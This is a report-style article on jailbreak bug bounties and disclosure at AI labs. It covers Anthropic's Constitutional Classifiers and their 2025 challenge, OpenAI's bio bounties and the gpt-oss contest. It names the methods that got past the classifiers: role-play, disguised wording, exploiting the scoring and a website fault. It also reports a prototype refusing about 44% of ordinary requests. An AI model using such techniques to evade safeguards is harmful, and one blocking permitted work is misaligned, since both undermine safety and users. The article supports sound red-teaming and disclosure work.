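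Anthropic went further for cyber jailbreaks after the government's action against Fable 5. When it published its draft severity scale, it invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can take part, publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic's programme for chemical and biological weapons jailbreaks is far more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. The timing makes that plausible, but security researchers have also had decades to work out customs for publishing flaws safely, which Anthropic could borrow.

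OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March but excluded jailbreaks. It periodically runs private programmes on particular harms, such as biological risks, and invites researchers to apply. It may still reward a report of some other flaw that leads directly to user harm if OpenAI can take a specific step to fix it. It won't reward a jailbreak that only makes the model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find, which rules out much of what people post on forums. The public programme accepts reports about ways to evade an account ban. The announcement contains no safe harbour for people who find jailbreaks outside the private programmes.

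Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have, according to AI Frontiers. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no way for users to describe how they got the answer, and no guarantee of a response. SpaceXAI directs people to the email address from which Barton-Cooper got his automated reply.

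A person who finds a serious jailbreak may therefore have no good way to report it, and some publish on X instead. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic has written about the risk that someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate and well-paid ways to report it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive the reports. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It tells all affected companies about a flaw, gives them limited time to fix it and then publishes an advisory, so no company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the center.

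The tool is at an early stage and works only if the labs cooperate. It would make reporting easier for people who don't know whom to contact at a lab, or don't trust the lab to act. But it can't protect them from a ban, because testing the jailbreak would still have broken the lab's rules, and only the lab can promise to overlook that.

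## What did Anthropic's 2025 public challenge find, and what do labs pay for now?

Labs pay mostly for universal jailbreaks that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and seldom for the kind shared on r/ChatGPTJailbreak. In the most public test for such universal jailbreaks, in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack its new safety classifiers and then published the results.

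### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic calls the system Constitutional Classifiers because it starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post announcing the method, gives the example that the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the accompanying paper, describes how Anthropic turns these rules into training data. A language model with no safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic then uses software to translate and reword the examples, and to rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. The list of permitted content matters because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might also block chemistry homework.

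Anthropic uses the examples to train two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for Claude's answer. As Claude writes, the second classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Early in training, the researchers graded this classifier on its estimate at each token. They gradually switched to grading it on its highest estimate so far, because one high estimate is enough to stop an answer.

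### The first test

Anthropic tested a prototype in a private bug bounty run with HackerOne. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 of them, based on their experience, free time and "demonstrated ethical judgment", and 183 actively took part. Over two months, they tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic says they spent more than 3,000 hours on it, which is the cautious end of the estimate by Sharma and colleagues, whose average figure was 4,720 hours.

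None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when the graders required only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the graders required about as much detail as that model would give, the best participant got six answers across all their reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000, because the rewards depended on how many questions a person got answered.

Participants tried DAN-style prompts, but none of the successful attacks used the familiar universal jailbreaks. The best reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some people reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others drew out very long answers that earned points through sheer length. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that a programming error had let the system keep sending text for a while after the classifier flagged it. They blamed the software around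 the classifier and didn't count the report, though a real attacker could still have exploited the error.

The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic therefore expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. It tested the new version on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons questions. These succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

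The 86% figure comes from a test set of unusually effective attacks, because Sharma and colleagues had already removed prompts that failed even against a model with no safety training. It therefore doesn't mean that most forum jailbreaks worked on Claude. The small rise in refusals is an average over all users, and refusals rose more noticeably for people asking about chemistry.

### Eight levels in seven days

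The public challenge ran from February 3 to February 10, 2025, and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. To pass a level, a participant had to get an answer that shared enough detail with an answer from a model without safeguards. A second copy of Claude graded the answers. A universal jailbreak had to work on all eight questions without substantial changes between questions.

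Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 as the people who passed the first level, so more people probably tried.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On February 9 Jan Leike, who works on safety at Anthropic, announced that someone had done so, though not with a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder (2025). By the end there were four winners, one of them a team of two:

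| Winner | Result |
|---|---|
| Valen Tagliabue | First to pass all eight levels, without a universal jailbreak |
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova | Passed with a universal jailbreak |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Passed with a "borderline-universal" jailbreak |
| Andres Aldana | Passed without a universal jailbreak |

Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was only borderline universal because it needed changes for some questions and needed parts of the answer to the last one. Anthropic had promised $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. It also gave prizes to the other two winners, bringing the total to $55,000.

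The most successful methods included role-play and disguised wording, both long familiar from the forums. Anthropic concluded that the classifiers can reduce the risk of misuse, especially alongside other defences. It argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants had a grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, but a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it would normally investigate users who kept triggering them and fix any weakness it found.

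Both points are reasonable, but the effort required is less reassuring. Each winner needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50, according to the Anthropic safeguards report. That would put off most hobbyists but not a group determined to build a weapon. And if one person posts the result on a forum, others can use it without repeating the work. Anthropic treats publicly available universal jailbreaks as the most important threat.

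However, a published jailbreak might not give its readers all the information they want. Even people who had passed seven levels needed at least three more hours to pass the eighth. On seven of the eight questions, jailbroken answers that passed also scored lower on average than answers from an unguarded model, although participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it later deployed may be easier to beat than the ones in the challenge because they are smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

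### What the critics said

On the day the challenge opened, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that he was disappointed Anthropic's first test had counted only universal jailbreaks as a success. He thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their simple model, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has about a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers for an entire ten-step process. But they assumed the steps were independent and equally hard. Someone who already knows most of the process may need only one answer, so Willison's objection holds for skilled attackers.

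Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who later claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5, had more complaints. VentureBeat reported at the time that a website fault on the first day let people advance without jailbreaking anything. On the Latent Space podcast (*Jailbreaking AGI*, 2025), Pliny described getting about four levels in, hitting the fault, and reaching the final screen by resubmitting an old answer. Anthropic fixed the fault, said its servers showed no winner, and sent Pliny back to the first level.

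Pliny then asked why anyone should start again, and whether Anthropic would release the data it was "farming from the community for free". The challenge had no prizes at that point. Anthropic added prizes on February 5 but did not release the data, and Pliny refused to compete without it.

The complaint about unpaid work was fair for the first two days and partly fair afterwards. The $55,000 in prize money comes to about $15 an hour across all 3,700 hours, and nearly everyone got nothing. Prize contests usually work this way, and people could stop at any time. Asanova seems to have been happy with the arrangement. She praised "the high return on investment for collaborative efforts" in HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, though she had won a prize and HackerOne had helped run the contest.

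Pliny argues that people should at least get to see the data from their collective work, after a delay if necessary. Other developers could have used it to train their own defences. But the full set would have included working jailbreaks and detailed answers about chemical weapons, and a delay wouldn't make those safe to publish. Anthropic released statistics and a general list of successful methods. It could perhaps have shared more with vetted researchers.

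Pliny also called the automated grader unreliable. Anthropic admitted that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth level, but calculated that rerunning it would have changed the result for only 0.26% of all submissions. That figure doesn't measure how often the grader passed answers that were too vague to be useful, which had been a problem in the first test.

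One of the podcast's hosts suggested that Anthropic had changed the rules after the challenge began by asking for a single jailbreak for all eight levels. This seems wrong, because VentureBeat reported that rule on the first day. Pliny made a better point by asking what counts as "one" jailbreak when the questions change and the attack takes several messages. Anthropic ended up calling one of its four winners borderline.

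### The classifiers since then

Anthropic (2025) launched another invitation-only bounty that May, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version of its safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it ended, the participants moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. The safeguards report puts such bounties at $1,500 to $26,000, depending on how well and how widely a jailbreak works. By then, Anthropic's bounties and other tests had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and the company said it had a remedy for each.

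On May 22 Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums or social media, if the jailbreaks revealed information related to biological threats. It already paid outside firms to look for jailbreaks on forums and black markets.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a redesign, Constitutional Classifiers++. The old classifiers checked requests and answers separately, so an attacker could get Claude to disguise a dangerous answer as something innocent. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement that checks each answer together with the request. The new classifier more than halved the number of successful attacks but needed 50% more computation.

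To reduce the computing power needed, Anthropic added a simpler first check that looks for signs of harmful content in Claude's internal activity. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the classifier, which uses more computing power. The first check can raise false alarms fairly often because they lead to a second check, not a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports that the final system uses a fortieth of the computing power that the combined classifier used alone. It adds about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude. In a month of real use, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

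Testers spent 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but they spent less than half as much time as the participants in the 2025 challenge, who did not find a universal jailbreak until the last two days. The low refusal rate also depends on the subject, because chemical weapons rarely come up in ordinary work, unlike the routine programming that Fable 5's classifiers sometimes block by mistake.

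### What the labs pay for

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounties and pays for them in private ones that cover biology. In July 2025, its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web, to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same sums but required that the winning prompt not set off OpenAI's moderation system.

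OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the test to five questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It kept the $25,000 top prize but dropped the $10,000 prize. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000, starting with GPT-5.6. The rules for the first three programmes put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and the permanent programme also requires an NDA.

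| Programme | Accepts | Top reward | Entry | Secrecy | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic challenge, February 2025 | Jailbreaks for chemical weapons questions | $20,000 | Open | Participants asked to follow its disclosure policy | Winners and statistics published |
| Anthropic bounty, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks for weapons questions | $25,000 | Application or invitation | No terms in the announcement | Brief summary only |
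| OpenAI biology bounties, 2025 to April 2026 | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | Application or invitation | NDA | None listed |
| OpenAI biology bounty, from July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Application | NDA | None listed |
| OpenAI gpt-oss contest, August 2025 | New flaws in an open model | Share of $500,000 | Open | Public write-ups | Published |
| Anthropic Fable 5 programme, July 2026 | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | None announced | Open | Timing agreed with Anthropic | None listed |
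| Google AI bounty, October 2025 | No jailbreaks | $20,000 for other flaws | Open | Not applicable to jailbreaks | None for jailbreaks |

Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether nobody won OpenAI's bounties because the safeguards were strong, or whether somebody won but had agreed not to disclose it. OpenAI may have raised the reward in July because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or simply because it wanted more applicants.

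For comparison, OpenAI pays up to $30,000 for an ordinary critical security flaw in its main products and up to $172,000, with bonuses, for an exceptional one (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A universal biology jailbreak therefore earns more than most serious security bugs.

In its HackerOne programme for Fable 5, Anthropic wants jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities it tries to block, such as writing malicious software or finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. It doesn't count tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, since Anthropic publishes those prompts itself.

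Google has the narrowest rules. It already excluded jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session (Google, 2023), and it kept that exclusion when it launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025. The new programme pays most for attacks that change another person's account or data (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Companies usually think of security bugs as harming someone other than the person who finds them. This approach fits jailbreaks badly, because the victim of a deepfake or a weapon may never have used Gemini.

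OpenAI's most open contest concerned gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run on a good home computer. The contest began in August 2025 on Kaggle, a data science competition website, and was aimed at researchers, developers and hobbyists, according to Infosecurity Magazine. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 5,900 people took part. The participant ndurner writes in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that it ended with a workshop where the winning teams presented their work, and that at least some entries are public on Kaggle. OpenAI could hardly have controlled access, because people were attacking copies on their own machines. It also can't repair those copies, so publishing the flaws carried a risk that it avoids with ChatGPT.

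### Could forum users take part?

Anyone on r/ChatGPTJailbreak could have entered Anthropic's public challenge or the gpt-oss contest, and anyone can still send Anthropic a cybersecurity jailbreak for Fable 5. Copying a popular prompt would not have helped much, because the gpt-oss contest was for flaws that nobody had identified before and Anthropic had trained its classifiers on known jailbreaks.

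The private bounties suit fewer forum users. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and requires them to already have a ChatGPT account, which is a problem for anyone it has banned. But Anthropic's first test admitted some "motivated newcomers" alongside academics and professional testers, so a lack of credentials did not always rule people out.

An NDA is a bigger obstacle for people who jailbreak models to share the results. John V, who belongs to a hacker collective with Pliny, told Latent Space that the group pushes companies to publish the data from its work, and that some then lose interest in hiring it. He also said that several AI security start-ups build their products with material collected from the group's Discord server, which has about 40,000 members. He didn't name the start-ups, but if he is right, companies are getting some of this work without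 paying for it.

Most forum users had found nothing that these programmes would pay for. No bounty in the table covers failures such as ChatGPT being persuaded to write erotica, or Gemini to undress a woman in a photograph.
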